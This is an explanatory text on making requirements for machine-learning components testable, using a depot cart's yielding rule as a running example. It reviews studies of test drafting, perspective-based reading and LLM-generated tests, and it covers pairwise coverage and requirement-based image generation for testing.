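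| How many failures are acceptable? | The safety team will decide | Incomplete |

The owner could try borrowing a legal definition of "yield". Under the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), an international treaty, a driver who must give way may not proceed if this might compel other drivers "to change the direction or speed of their vehicle abruptly". This supports Ben's reading, but "abruptly" is vague. Traffic laws contain many such words. Iowa Code's *Entering intersections from different highways* (2025) and the North Carolina law that Denning explains in *Who Has the Right of Way?* both include a rule for two vehicles that reach an intersection at "approximately the same time". A tester can't wait for a court to decide what the phrase means after a collision, because she needs a number before she runs the test.

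The owner's first rewrite reads: "At a depot junction without signs, the cart shall enter only if it will be clear at least 2 seconds before any vehicle on the road to its left would arrive at its current speed." Ann and Ben find a fault when they fill in new cards. A stopped van would never arrive at its current speed, so the rule allows the cart to pull out in front of a van that has stopped at the junction and is about to move off.

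The owner suggests an exception for vans that are waiting to cross, as opposed to parked ones. But Ben can't tell from the cart's camera images which vans are parked, and neither can the people who would have to label the training data. The owner therefore gives up the distinction and accepts that the cart will sometimes wait for a parked van. After this round, the requirement has become five:

1. At a depot junction without signs, the cart shall enter only if it will be clear at least 2 seconds before any vehicle on the road to its left would arrive at its current speed.
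2. For this purpose, a vehicle that is stationary within 5 metres of the junction counts as arriving immediately. "Vehicle" means a van, forklift, ridden bicycle or other cart.
3. If the cart has waited for 20 seconds, it shall ask the control room for instructions and follow them.
4. The cart shall follow a guard's hand signals, even where they conflict with requirement 1.
5. On public roads, the cart shall follow Maine's traffic law instead of requirements 1 to 3.

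Splitting the sentence into separate requirements makes a failure easier to interpret. Bloomfield and colleagues list "unitary" as a desirable quality, meaning that each requirement should address one issue. If the cart ignores a guard, the tester can record a failure of requirement 4 without deciding whether the cart also failed to yield.

Requirement 5 still needs work because Maine's law also contains vague phrases, such as "immediate hazard". Somebody also has to justify the 2 seconds and set a pass mark, which the section on pedestrian braking covers.

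The rewrite also lets the developers calculate how far away the detector must detect vans. At the depot's speed limit of 30 km/h, a van covers 32 metres in the 3.8 seconds that a moving cart needs (1.8 to cross and 2 to spare). A cart that has stopped and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared takes 4.2 seconds to cross, so with the same 2 seconds to spare, it has to detect vans 52 metres away. It can't do this at junctions where a warehouse blocks the view, so the owner has to clarify the requirement for those junctions.

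### Quality attribute scenarios

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University has developed a similar form for machine learning, called a quality attribute scenario. Each scenario briefly sets out an event and a measurable response for one quality attribute, a property such as speed or robustness that describes how well a component does its job. In *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024) proposed deriving a model's test cases from these scenarios. They planned to record the scenarios more formally in MLTE, a process and software package for testing learned components.

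MLTE's form, the Negotiation Card, now has a field for each part of a scenario. Model developers fill it in together with the people who need the system. For the cart's detector, they might write:

- **Stimulus:** an image of a van 52 metres away
- **Source:** the left camera
- **Environment:** normal operation in daylight
- **Response:** the detector reports a vehicle
- **Response measure:** within 0.2 seconds, for at least 99% of such images

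The software assembles these entries into a sentence, and the team adjusts the entries until the sentence is clear. Each scenario also gets an identifier that links it to its test cases, so if somebody later changes the 52 metres, the team can find the tests that depend on that distance.

A team can fill in every part of a scenario and still leave the requirement ambiguous. In one of MLTE's own examples, an app's model must identify garden flowers correctly "regardless of garden location" at least 90% of the time. The 90% could apply to all the photos together or to each garden separately. Suppose the model is right for 97% of the photos from each of three gardens and 69% of those from a fourth, with the same number of photos from each. It averages 90%, so it passes under the first reading and fails under the second. The example is about fairness between locations, so the second reading is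 probably the intended one.

In another example, the model must identify flowers in blurry photos at the same rate as in sharp ones. The scenario has no limit on how blurry the photos may be and no tolerance on "the same rate". Suppose a model is right 90% of the time whether or not a photo is blurry. If a tester shows it 200 blurry photos and 200 different sharp ones, it will get exactly the same number right in both sets about 7% of the time. The tester would have spotted both gaps by filling in the range and tolerance fields of a test card. Developers may still catch them in a later MLTE step, when they define the metric, the measurement method and the passing condition.

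The Negotiation Card has some useful fields that the test card lacks. The team has to describe the risks of false positives and false negatives separately. For the cart, a false positive means stopping for a shadow and a false negative means driving out in front of a van.

According to MLTE's instructions, if a model falls short of its baseline in early tests, the team should check whether the card needs to change before retraining the model. This is sensible when the tests have exposed an unrealistic requirement. But it also lets a team lower the requirement until the model passes, so the team should keep the old version of the card and record who approved each change.

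Teams also need help remembering which properties to write scenarios about. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, merged the duplicates, and arrived at 30 that a tester can check on the component itself. They also asked 22 practitioners which properties people do or should test. Of the 128 answers, about 19% were accuracy, and latency and bias made up about 6% each. The survey was small and by invitation, but it suggests that without a prompt, many teams would write scenarios for accuracy and few other properties.

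Lewis and colleagues separate component attributes from those that only the whole system can have. Only the whole cart can yield, so a tester needs the cart, or a simulation of it, to check the 2-second gap. She can test the detector alone to check whether it detects vans 52 metres away.

### Listing the cases the author had in mind

Ann and Ben worked from the same seven words, and neither card mentions rain, darkness or mud on the left camera. Rob Ashmore, a researcher at Dstl, describes a way to find such omissions in his 2019 blog post *The importance of intent*. He starts from what the requirement is for and lists the situations in which its author would want it to hold.

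His example is an aircraft whose thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, should be available only on the ground. Engineers could put a switch on each main undercarriage strut and treat the aircraft as landed when both switches register weight. In case a switch is damaged, they could also treat it as landed when one switch registers weight and the wheel beside it is spinning. They then consider the weather. In a crosswind, the aircraft may touch down on one side first, and on a wet runway the wheel may slide instead of spinning. If both happen together, the aircraft is on the ground but meets neither condition.

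The engineers can keep adding conditions to this logic, but a learned component has no written rule for them to correct. Ashmore therefore suggests asking how the training data represent each case on the list and how verification addresses it.

Suppose the cart's team lists vans at dusk, cyclists in rain, forklifts whose loads hide the cab, and mud on the left camera. They find thousands of training images of vans at dusk, 30 of cyclists in rain, and none of the other two. If they test only vans and cyclists, they can't tell from a good score how the cart performs with forklifts or mud. They can collect data on mud by smearing some on the lens and driving around the depot. Data on other cases is harder to collect, and Ashmore notes that collecting it for some system failures would be unethical.

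Answering the two questions doesn't determine how many images are enough. Thirty pictures of one cyclist on one wet afternoon may do little to help the detector recognize other cyclists. The list also depends on who writes it, so Ann and Ben could draft theirs separately, as they did with their cards.

### Other ways to write the requirement

The rewritten yielding requirements are ordinary sentences. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components*, compare natural language with five alternatives for autonomous vehicles, using a sample operational design domain and system architecture. They also propose a method of their own that sets requirements out in a table. Applied to the cart, the alternatives might look like this:

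- A user story gives somebody's reason for wanting the behaviour: "As a van driver, I want the cart to let me through so that I don't have to brake." This would have settled Ann and Ben's argument about "yield", but it contains no numbers.
- A use case lists the steps of an encounter and what happens when one goes wrong. Its author has to decide what the cart does if the van never moves.
- A behavioural diagram shows states such as "approaching", "waiting" and "crossing", with arrows between them. The four-cart deadlock would show up as a missing arrow out of "waiting".
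- Data can serve as the requirement, in the form of labelled recordings of carts that yield correctly or incorrectly.
- A formal specification expresses the 2-second rule as an inequality between arrival times. A computer can then check every run, provided that something else has correctly identified the vehicles.

A team can use several of these for one requirement. The user story records the purpose, the formula gives a precise test of the gap, and labelled images are still needed to decide what counts as a van. Tables help testers because an empty cell is easier to notice than a condition missing from a sentence.

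### When to stop

Ann and Ben could keep refining forever, for example by asking whether a bicycle arrives when its front wheel reaches the junction or when the rider does. DevelopSense's *Two Cheers for Ambiguity* (2008) recommends looking for "ambiguity that matters". On this view, a requirement is testable if it helps people ask and answer the question "Is there a problem here?", even if it isn't perfectly precise.

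One way to apply this is to take each remaining difference between the cards and look for a realistic run that would pass on one card and fail on the other. Suppose Ann measures a van's arrival from the kerb and Ben measures it from a painted line 20 centimetres away. At 30 km/h, this changes the gap by about 0.02 seconds, which matters only for runs very close to the 2-second limit. They can pick either line and write it down. The difference between requiring a stop and requiring that no one else has to brake changed the verdict on an ordinary crossing, so they were right to send it to the owner.

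They should also stop rewriting when the remaining disagreement isn't about wording. If Ann and Ben agree on the definition of a van but label the same dark, blurred image differently, adding another sentence to the requirement won't help. The team needs better images, a rule for handling uncertain labels, or a narrower requirement. If it chooses none of these, it should record the problem as a defeater in the safety case.

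When only the owner can fill a blank, the testers shouldn't invent an answer just to finish the card. They can mark the blank as open, name the person who has to decide, and run the tests that don't depend on the answer. Ann and Ben can measure the cart's gaps before anyone has chosen a pass mark, but they can't yet report that the cart passed.

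## How well test drafting finds requirement defects

Ann and Ben sent the owner eight questions about one short sentence, but a constructed example can't show how often drafting works on real requirements or how many defects it misses. Researchers have run experiments on drafting since the 1990s, using requirements for conventional software such as cash machines. People who drafted test cases or other working documents usually found somewhat more defects than people who read the requirements as they normally would. Comparisons with checklists gave mixed results. The average reader nearly always missed more than half of the defects.

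### Reading as a tester

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a requirements document as one of the people who will work from it. One reviewer sketches a design, another writes a user's manual, and a third drafts test cases. Basili, Green and colleagues tried this with software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, 1996).

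The reviewer who reads as a tester makes up one or more tests for each requirement and asks five questions as she goes:

1. Do I have enough information to identify what I'm testing and my criteria for judging it?
2. Would another requirement give me a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Can I be sure that the test will yield the correct value in the correct units?
4. Could a developer read this requirement differently, and would that affect my test?
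5. Does the requirement make sense, given what I know about the application?

Reviewers use the second question to find inconsistent requirements and the fourth to find ambiguous ones. The fourth is hard for a reviewer to answer alone, because she has to imagine a reading that hasn't occurred to her. Ann and Ben avoided this problem by filling in their cards separately.

Twelve developers took part in a pilot in November 1994, and 14 others took part in a second run in June 1995. On the first day, each developer reviewed two documents with the laboratory's usual method, looking for kinds of problem that had come up in earlier projects. Two days later, each learned one of the three perspectives and applied it to two different documents. Two documents described everyday systems (a cash machine and a parking garage), and two described NASA flight software. The researchers had planted between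 15 and 29 defects in each of the four. The people who marked the reviews didn't know which method the reviewer had used.

The table shows the average share of the defects that they found.

| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, perspective | Team of three, usual method | Team of three, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
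| 1995, everyday systems | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

Basili and colleagues simulated teams by combining the defects that three separate readers had found, then averaged the results over every possible team. To check whether the perspectives mattered, they swapped readers between the experiment's two groups in every possible way, recalculated the advantage each time, and ranked the results. If the method had no effect, the real grouping would be equally likely to take any rank. For the everyday systems in 1995, the real grouping ranked second out of 3,003. The result for the NASA documents that year was also statistically significant, but neither 1994 result reached the usual 5% level. For individual readers, only the 1995 result on everyday systems was significant.

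These figures don't measure test drafting alone, because they combine testers with designers and users. Everyone also used the usual method first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, and no control group repeated the usual method on the second day. Tiredness may have played a part too. The clearest improvement was on the everyday documents, which the developers read last on the first day and first on the second.

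Some developers also went back to their old habits. One more experienced developer said, "I reverted to what I normally do." Years of experience as a tester, designer or user had little connection with how many defects a reader found from that perspective.

In a later experiment, *Are the perspectives really different?* (2000), Regnell, Runeson and Thelin assigned ten graduate students to each of the three perspectives. The students who read as testers used equivalence partitioning, dividing the possible inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and testing an example from each. They found about as many defects as the others, in total and per hour, and the three groups found mostly the same ones. According to the researchers' simulation, 30 students were enough to reveal even fairly small differences.

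This result suggests that sketching a design or describing how someone would use the system may work as well as drafting tests for exposing defects, perhaps because all three force the reader to do something with each requirement. Drafting tests still has a practical advantage, because somebody has to write the test cases anyway.

### Tests against checklists

Many companies already review requirements with a checklist, so a team choosing a method needs to know whether drafting tests works better. *Test-case Driven versus Checklist-based Inspections of Software Requirements*, by Fogelström and Gorschek, provides the most direct comparison. The test-case driven method they tested began at Danaher Motion, a Swedish company that received more requirements than it could inspect thoroughly. A test engineer drafts rough test cases from the requirements, notes the problems, and discusses them with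 the product manager who owns the requirements. After the manager corrects the requirements, the engineer updates the tests and attaches them to the requirements for developers to use.

In the experiment, 21 master's students drafted tests from a four-page requirements document for a cash machine and used a nine-question checklist to review another four-page document for an online shop. The researchers counted only major faults, such as missing information and contradictions, and ignored spelling mistakes.

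| | Checklist | Test drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Major faults found, first group | 27% | 39% |
| Major faults found, second group | 20% | 31% |
| Major faults per hour, first group | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Major faults per hour, second group | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Reports that were false alarms, first group | 63% | 51% |
| Reports that were false alarms, second group | 62% | 42% |

In both groups, students found a significantly larger share of the faults by drafting tests than by using the checklist, about one and a half more faults per student. The differences in faults found per hour went in opposite directions in the two groups and weren't significant. The second group spent 97 minutes drafting tests and 54 on the checklist, but the drafting also gave them a set of draft tests.

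The two groups used the methods in opposite orders, which helps to rule out practice as the explanation. But every student drafted tests for the cash machine and used the checklist on the shop. If the faults in the cash-machine document were easier to spot, test drafting would look more effective than it is. Fogelström and Gorschek tried to prevent this by giving the documents similar lengths and kinds of fault and asking independent experts to compare them. A stronger design would have had half the students use each method on each document.

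Evidence from industry is similar but harder to interpret. Berling and Runeson (2003), in *Evaluation of a Perspective Based Review Method Applied in an Industrial Setting*, studied a project that switched from checklists to reading requirements from a tester's perspective. Faults found per requirement rose sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.3, but faults found per hour rose only from 1.2 to 1.9. These rates imply that engineers spent about two and a half minutes on each requirement with the checklist and more than nine with the new method, so much of the improvement may have come from extra time. The requirements may also have changed between the earlier and later parts of the project, and Berling and Runeson say they can't tell what caused the difference.

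Other results favour the checklist. In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) statistically combined the available experiments. Teams using perspectives found more defects in requirements than teams without a set method, but fewer than teams with checklists. He found strong signs of researcher bias, so the results favouring perspectives may partly reflect who ran the experiments. His analysis covers teams rather than testers working alone, so it doesn't directly contradict the student experiment.

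Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004), in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, repeated the NASA comparison with Brazilian undergraduates, using a checklist instead of the usual method. Perspectives did better on one of the two documents, but in the first of two runs the checklist did better on the other. The documents were the cash machine and the parking garage from the NASA experiment, in which researchers by then counted 37 and 32 defects, up from 29 and 27. It was hard to know how many defects there were, even in a 17-page document that researchers had deliberately filled with them. A reader who found ten defects in the cash-machine document would have scored 34% on the old count and 27% on the new one.

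A team can combine the methods by having the tester draft her tests and then go through a short checklist of things that tests tend to leave out. A requirement that passes both checks may still be defective, because a single reader in these experiments missed most of the faults.

### Ambiguities that nobody notices

As with the water tank, a tester can draft a good test from one reading of a requirement without noticing the other. Kamsties and colleagues measured something similar when they had students in Germany turn an ordinary requirements document into a model in a specification language, which forces the writer to be definite. The students noticed only 9% of the ambiguities and interpreted 72% correctly. They got between 19% and 28% wrong, depending on whether the 72% includes the ones they noticed.

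Inspections designed to find ambiguity did better. Teams of three reviewers, working a total of four and a half hours, found 18% of the ambiguities with a general technique and 25% with one adapted to the kind of system. The technique combines a checklist of types of ambiguity with exercises, such as listing how each requirement affects the others.

One example comes from a safety system in a nuclear power plant. The system sends a signal to start emergency equipment when the pressure falls below a "low" threshold. An operator can block the signal by pressing a button, but a "manual block" is permitted only while the pressure is below a second threshold. This rule could mean that the operator may press the button only below the second threshold, or that the block must also end when the pressure rises above it.

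Suppose a tester presses the button while the pressure is above the threshold. The system should refuse under either reading, so her test doesn't reveal the ambiguity. If she presses it below the threshold and then lets the pressure rise, she has to decide whether the block should still be in place, and the requirement doesn't specify this. So whether drafting exposes an ambiguity can depend on which situation the tester chooses. It helps to include a test in which each condition stops being true after the system has acted on it.

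Kamsties and colleagues think the most effective approach is to compare several people's interpretations, as Ann and Ben did. They consider this practical only for small sets of requirements, but a language model might make it practical for large ones because it can draft the same test many times at little cost.

### Language models that draft tests

Researchers were automatically generating tests from requirements long before modern language models. *Requirements-Based Test Generation*, by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), surveys 267 papers on the subject. They write that ambiguity can make ordinary language unsuitable for automatic test generation, and also that generating tests early can detect ambiguities. Both can be true, but detecting an ambiguity this way requires the software to stop and report it, and software that has to produce a test may simply pick one interpretation.

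*AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), by Orimoloye and Reza, reviews 26 studies of AI methods. No method met all six of the survey's criteria, which include handling ambiguity and controlling hallucination (a model's tendency to invent things). To show how common hallucination is, Orimoloye and Reza cite a benchmark in which 19.5% of 5,000 ChatGPT answers contained it. Those answers weren't specifically test cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often generated tests are wrong.

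Hallucination and silent interpretation also need different checks. If a model invents a two-second limit, a reviewer can catch it by checking the requirement. But when the model picks one of two possible meanings, the test still matches the requirement's wording, and a reviewer who read it the same way may approve it.

In *Req2Road*, Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues (2026) tried generating tests for a vehicle system that responds when somebody leaves a child in a parked car. The system first alerts the driver. If nobody responds, it takes further measures such as sounding the horn, adjusting the air conditioning and calling the emergency services. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned the specification's 36 requirements into tests in Gherkin, a format whose "given", "when" and "then" steps people can read and a computer can execute. Other models matched the steps to the car's signals and wrote the test code.

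The model produced Gherkin scenarios that ran without modification for 32 of the 36 requirements (89%). The other four needed adjustments, mostly because of poorly specified edge cases and "or" conditions that didn't list all the options. Zyberaj and colleagues also report that they often had to clarify vague or intertwined requirements. This is some evidence that drafting with a model exposes defects, although they didn't count the defects they found this way.

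The 89% doesn't measure the share of requirements that were sound, because the researchers removed duplicates and inconsistent wording before they started. A scenario also counts as runnable if the model resolved an ambiguity without flagging it, and one of the published examples shows how this can happen.

The requirement concerns a car with two batteries, a large one that drives it and a 12-volt one. If either is below a certain level, the system must use as little energy as possible for cooling or ventilation. If "SOC" (the state of charge) is below a critical level, a different rule takes precedence. The requirement doesn't specify which battery "SOC" refers to. In the generated scenario, the different rule takes precedence if either battery is below the critical level.

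Suppose the critical level is 10%, the large battery is at 60% and the 12-volt battery is at 5%. Under the scenario, the critical rule applies. But if "SOC" means the large battery, or if both batteries have to be critical, the car should continue with low-energy cooling. Another requirement or a human reviewer may have settled which reading is correct, but someone who reads only the scenario can't tell that there was more than one.

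The model had instructions to ask for clarification if anything seemed ambiguous or inconsistent. The paper doesn't report how often the model asked. That measurement would have been useful, because asking about everything would waste the owner's time and never asking may leave defects unnoticed.

A tester could look for hidden choices by generating several drafts and comparing them. As with test cards, matching drafts don't prove that a requirement is clear. If the model is set to always pick its most likely next word, the drafts will be nearly identical however ambiguous the requirement is. Using different models, or giving one model different roles, might produce more varied readings.

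Disagreement isn't always informative either. One draft may start with a battery at 15% and another at 18% without interpreting the requirement differently. The differences matter when they change a verdict, and the tester can find these by applying each draft's pass rule to the same recorded runs. In the battery example, the drafts would give different verdicts on the run with the large battery at 60% and the 12-volt battery at 5%. The tester could then ask the owner what the air conditioning should do in that case.

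People still have to check the results. In *Req2Road*, reviewing and correcting the Gherkin took one to five minutes per requirement, or about half an hour to three hours for all 36. Adapting the code and checking its expected results took another 5 to 20 minutes per scenario. When the researchers combined three requirements in one scenario, two of the three models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, wrote no fully correct scripts. Newer models may do better, but when a generated test fails, the tester still has to consider whether the model misunderstood a sound requirement.

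Zyberaj and colleagues plan to introduce faults, such as a shifted time limit or a missing step, and measure whether their tests catch them. This would show whether the tests detect faulty software. To find out whether drafting tests detects faulty requirements, researchers would have to plant defects in the requirements and count how many the model reports, responds to with a question, or resolves without comment. None of these studies provides those three counts for a language model. The closest figures are those for the German students.

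### Evidence for learned systems

The experiments with human readers all used conventional software. *Req2Road* concerns a vehicle, and the team ran one generated test in a real car with a dummy in a child seat. But the software under test was a hand-written prototype of the air-conditioning response. The published test also assumes the system has already detected a child, so it doesn't check whether the system can recognise one, which is the part that would depend on machine learning.

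None of these studies measures how many requirement defects people or models find by drafting tests for a learned autonomous system, and nobody seems to have published one that does. The existing results may not apply to such systems. A researcher can delete a withdrawal limit from a cash-machine document and know what is missing because the complete version exists, but nobody has a complete version of "detect pedestrians". Some defects also don't show up in the written requirements. For example, Ann and Ben's owner gave up the distinction between parked and waiting vans only after Ben found that he couldn't see it in the camera images.

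An experiment could start with old requirements from real projects on perception or driving. The projects' records would show which requirements the developers later had to correct and why, for example because a test had revealed that a requirement omitted wheelchair users. Researchers would give the original versions to engineers who hadn't worked on those projects. One group would fill in test cards, one would use a checklist and one would read as usual, all for the same length of time. Researchers should try each method on every document, which the Swedish student experiment didn't do.

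Half of each group should also get sample images and try to label them. If they find defects that the others miss, drafting on paper isn't enough for learned components. A panel that doesn't know who used which method would then judge every reported defect, including those missing from the projects' records, because the records contain only the problems that somebody noticed.

In Fogelström and Gorschek's experiment, the share of faults that students found typically had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and the two methods differed by about 12 points. If engineers vary as much, researchers would need about 22 people per method for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 86 per method for a 6-point difference.

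Counting defects would not show whether correcting them helps. The researchers could give the original requirements to one new group of testers and the corrected requirements to another, then ask both groups to judge the same 50 recorded drives. If drafting had found defects that matter, the testers with the corrected version should agree with each other on more verdicts than the testers with the original. The owner should also check that the verdicts are the ones she wanted, since a clear requirement can still be wrong.

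Researchers could use the same documents to test language models. They could compare a single draft, ten drafts whose verdicts a tester compares, and drafting by a model that may ask the owner up to five questions. For each known defect, they would record whether the method exposed it or produced a test that hid it. They should choose projects whose records have never been public, because a model trained on the corrected requirements might reproduce the correction without detecting the defect.

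## Describing the situations to be tested

A test card can give a range, such as a pedestrian 1.1 to 1.9 metres tall, but each run needs one particular person at one distance in one kind of weather. To turn the card into a set of inputs, the tester defines observable features, divides each feature's range into classes, and decides which classes to combine.

### From a phrase to a list of features

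A feature glossary lists the terms that describe a scene and gives a rule for deciding when each one applies. In "partly hidden pedestrians at night", for example, "partly hidden" could mean that other objects cover 30% to 70% of the pedestrian's outline, as seen from the camera. "Night" could mean that the sun is more than 6 degrees below the horizon, which the tester can calculate from the time and place of a recording.

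Even a distance is ambiguous unless the test description states which points it is measured between. If two cars are each 4.5 metres long and their centres are 10 metres apart, the gap between their bumpers is 5.5 metres.

The classes shouldn't leave gaps. If "fully visible" means less than 10% covered and the other class doesn't include 20%, no test will include a person who is 20% covered.

With equivalence partitioning, one example from each class is enough only if the system handles every example in the class the same way. A learned component may detect one partly hidden man and miss another, so the tester needs many images for each class. These images should vary in whatever the glossary does not specify, such as clothing and background.

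### Covering every pair

Suppose the glossary has three features with two classes each: light (day or night), weather (dry or rain) and visibility (full or partial). These make eight combinations, but four tests are enough for pairwise coverage, which requires each pair of classes from different features to occur together at least once.

| Test | Light | Weather | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Full |
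| 2 | Day | Rain | Partial |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Partial |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Full |

A reader can check this by hand, two columns at a time. The light and weather columns contain all four possible pairs (day-dry, day-rain, night-dry and night-rain), and the other two pairs of columns are also complete.

The saving grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with two classes each make 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair. The 16,856 combinations of road sign, time of day, weather and obstruction that Hawkins and colleagues counted shrink to 344. (They can't shrink further, because each of the 43 signs has to appear at each of the eight degrees of obstruction.)

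The four tests leave out a partly hidden pedestrian on a rainy night, which is probably the hardest of the eight cases. A detector that can handle any two of these difficulties but not all three passes every test in the table. The tester can add that case by hand if she suspects a problem. She may also have to remove combinations that hardly ever occur. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

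Pairwise coverage can't reveal a feature that is missing from the glossary. Sahu and Carlan found this with a network that marks railway track in images taken from the front of trains and trams. The images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels. But the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, and nobody had included fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the 1,000 test images, the network's score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. (The score measures how well the areas that the network marks overlap with the areas that people marked.)

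They propose a four-step process for collecting test data:

1. Choose a measure of the data, such as pair coverage, and identify the kind of defect it can expose.
2. Take the measurement, and collect more data if it falls short of the target.
3. Run the component on the new data. If it performs worse than before, the new data have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another measure to look for other kinds of defect.

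They also tested a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.3% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow.

The third step needs an extra check, because bad test data also lower a component's performance. Fog so thick that nobody could see the track, for example, would lower the score even further. In one of their experiments, the stop-sign network missed 98.3% of the signs in synthetic images, which they had altered to produce patterns of activity inside the network that the original images hadn't. The paper doesn't report whether a person could still see the stop signs in the altered images. If a person couldn't, the misses don't show how the network would perform on the road.

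Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough for a pair to count as covered, so they recommend checking how many images show each situation. A network that misses a third of stop signs in snow would still pass a test with one snowy sign about two-thirds of the time.

They altered existing images because collecting new ones would have taken too long. They leave open whether synthetic data can replace real data. Artificial snow may also differ from real snow, which sticks to signs as well as falling in front of them.

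### Generating images from a requirement

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, generate test images from the requirement itself. They write each requirement in a fixed form:

> If *precondition*, then the learned component shall *postcondition*.

The precondition describes the scene, and the postcondition states what must then be true of the component's output. In one driving requirement, the precondition is that a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The postcondition is that the component does not accelerate. Such a requirement covers only part of good driving, but any correct component should satisfy it.

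The method has four steps. First, software labels the training images with glossary terms. For the driving images, it uses a scene graph, a diagram in which points represent the car, the lanes and other objects, and links represent relations such as "in" or "left of". By following the links from the car, the software can work out that another vehicle is in the lane to the left. Distances fall into classes, so "within 10 metres" combines the classes up to 4 metres, 4 to 7 metres and 7 to 10 metres.

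Next, the researchers select the training images that satisfy the precondition and fine-tune an image generator called Flux on them, which means training it a little further. They fine-tune it separately for each requirement, which took between 52 and 83 minutes on average, depending on the dataset. They then prompt the generator with the precondition to produce new images, run the component on those images, and check its output with a formula, such as "acceleration is zero or less".

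Flux needs fine-tuning to reproduce the view from the car's camera. Without it, Flux generated images that showed cars coming towards the camera and changed the camera's height.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four datasets.

| Dataset | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 6 | A very thick 7 gets the label 7 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 6 | A bald person with glasses gets the label "eyeglasses" |
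| Simulated driving (SGSM) | 7 | With a vehicle within 7 m in the lane to the left, the car does not steer left |
| Photographs of objects and animals (ImageNet) | 4 | An animal with no limbs and no ears gets the label of some kind of snake |

The if-then form doesn't guarantee a sound requirement. A slug has no limbs or ears either, so a network that correctly labelled one would violate the last example. The insect requirement caused a similar problem in practice when some networks labelled a picture of a moth on a daisy as a daisy. The requirement doesn't specify what to do when a picture contains two prominent things.

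The driving dataset consists of 10,885 images from one town in the CARLA driving simulator. When the researchers call their generated driving images realistic, they mean that the images resemble the simulator's. They also measured diversity by comparing the generated images with the training images that satisfied the precondition. If those training images contain no motorcycles, a generator that never draws one can still score well on diversity.

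### How many images matched, and what failed

To check whether the images satisfied their preconditions, Mozumder and colleagues trained a classifier for each glossary term, for example to detect whether the car is in the leftmost lane. They generated 100 images for each requirement, repeated this ten times, and counted an image as a match if the classifiers' outputs together satisfied the precondition. Across 19 requirements (all except those for ImageNet), 91.9% of the images matched. For the driving requirements, the average was 82.3%, ranging from 65% to 97%.

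Some of the shortfall comes from the classifiers, which confirmed only about 95% of the driving preconditions on simulator images that already had the right labels. The researchers also looked at samples for the requirement with the 65% result, which applies when the car is in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection. All but one of the samples that the classifiers had rejected clearly satisfied the precondition.

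For the faults, they generated 1,000 tests per requirement, again ten times. Some tests failed for 17 of the 19 requirements. Of the seven driving requirements, two had no failures, two had pass rates of 99.7%, and three had pass rates below 90%.

Several of the researchers independently examined 30 failures from each case where the pass rate was below 90%. They judged every image realistic and almost always agreed on whether it satisfied the precondition.

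One requirement was that the car accelerate when its light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres in front. The researchers sampled 30 images from failed tests of this requirement. Every image showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the precondition was not met and the component was right not to accelerate. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 11.3% for this requirement, but that is a share of all the tests, and all the failures the researchers examined were false positives.

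The researchers suspected that the generator hadn't learned distances precisely, and noted that people also find it hard to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5. They removed the training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again. Only one test in 1,000 then failed, and its image didn't satisfy the precondition either. But a green light with a vehicle 20 metres ahead does satisfy the precondition, so they reduced the false alarms partly by leaving out a situation the requirement covers.

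They examined only failures, but a pass is also meaningless if the image doesn't satisfy the precondition. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images satisfy the precondition, and the component fails on 80 of those and passes on the other 920 images. The pass rate is 92% for all the images but 90% for the 800 that satisfy the precondition.

The requirement to decelerate at a red or yellow light produced many genuine failures. In the failing images the researchers describe, the red light was far down the road. They suggest a developer might limit the requirement to lights within 25 metres.

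### A following-distance rule that ignores speed

The 10-metre requirement stands in for a Virginia law. Section 46.2-816 of the Code of Virginia, *Following too closely*, forbids drivers from following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the state of the road. The law specifies no distance, so Mozumder and colleagues consulted the *Virginia Driver's Manual*, published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The manual recommends a gap of two seconds below 35 mph, three seconds from 35 to 45 mph, and four seconds from 46 to 70 mph.

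They reason that a car within 10 metres is already too close, because 10 metres is less than the shortest of these gaps. Since the requirement forbids only acceleration and doesn't demand braking, they conclude that any car that violates it also breaks the law.

The paper doesn't convert the manual's gaps into metres. At 18 km/h (about 11 mph), a car covers 10 metres in two seconds, so below that speed the two-second gap is shorter than 10 metres.

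| Speed | Recommended gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h (6 mph) | 2 seconds | 5.6 m |
| 18 km/h (11 mph) | 2 seconds | 10 m |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 2 seconds | 28 m |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 4 seconds | 111 m |

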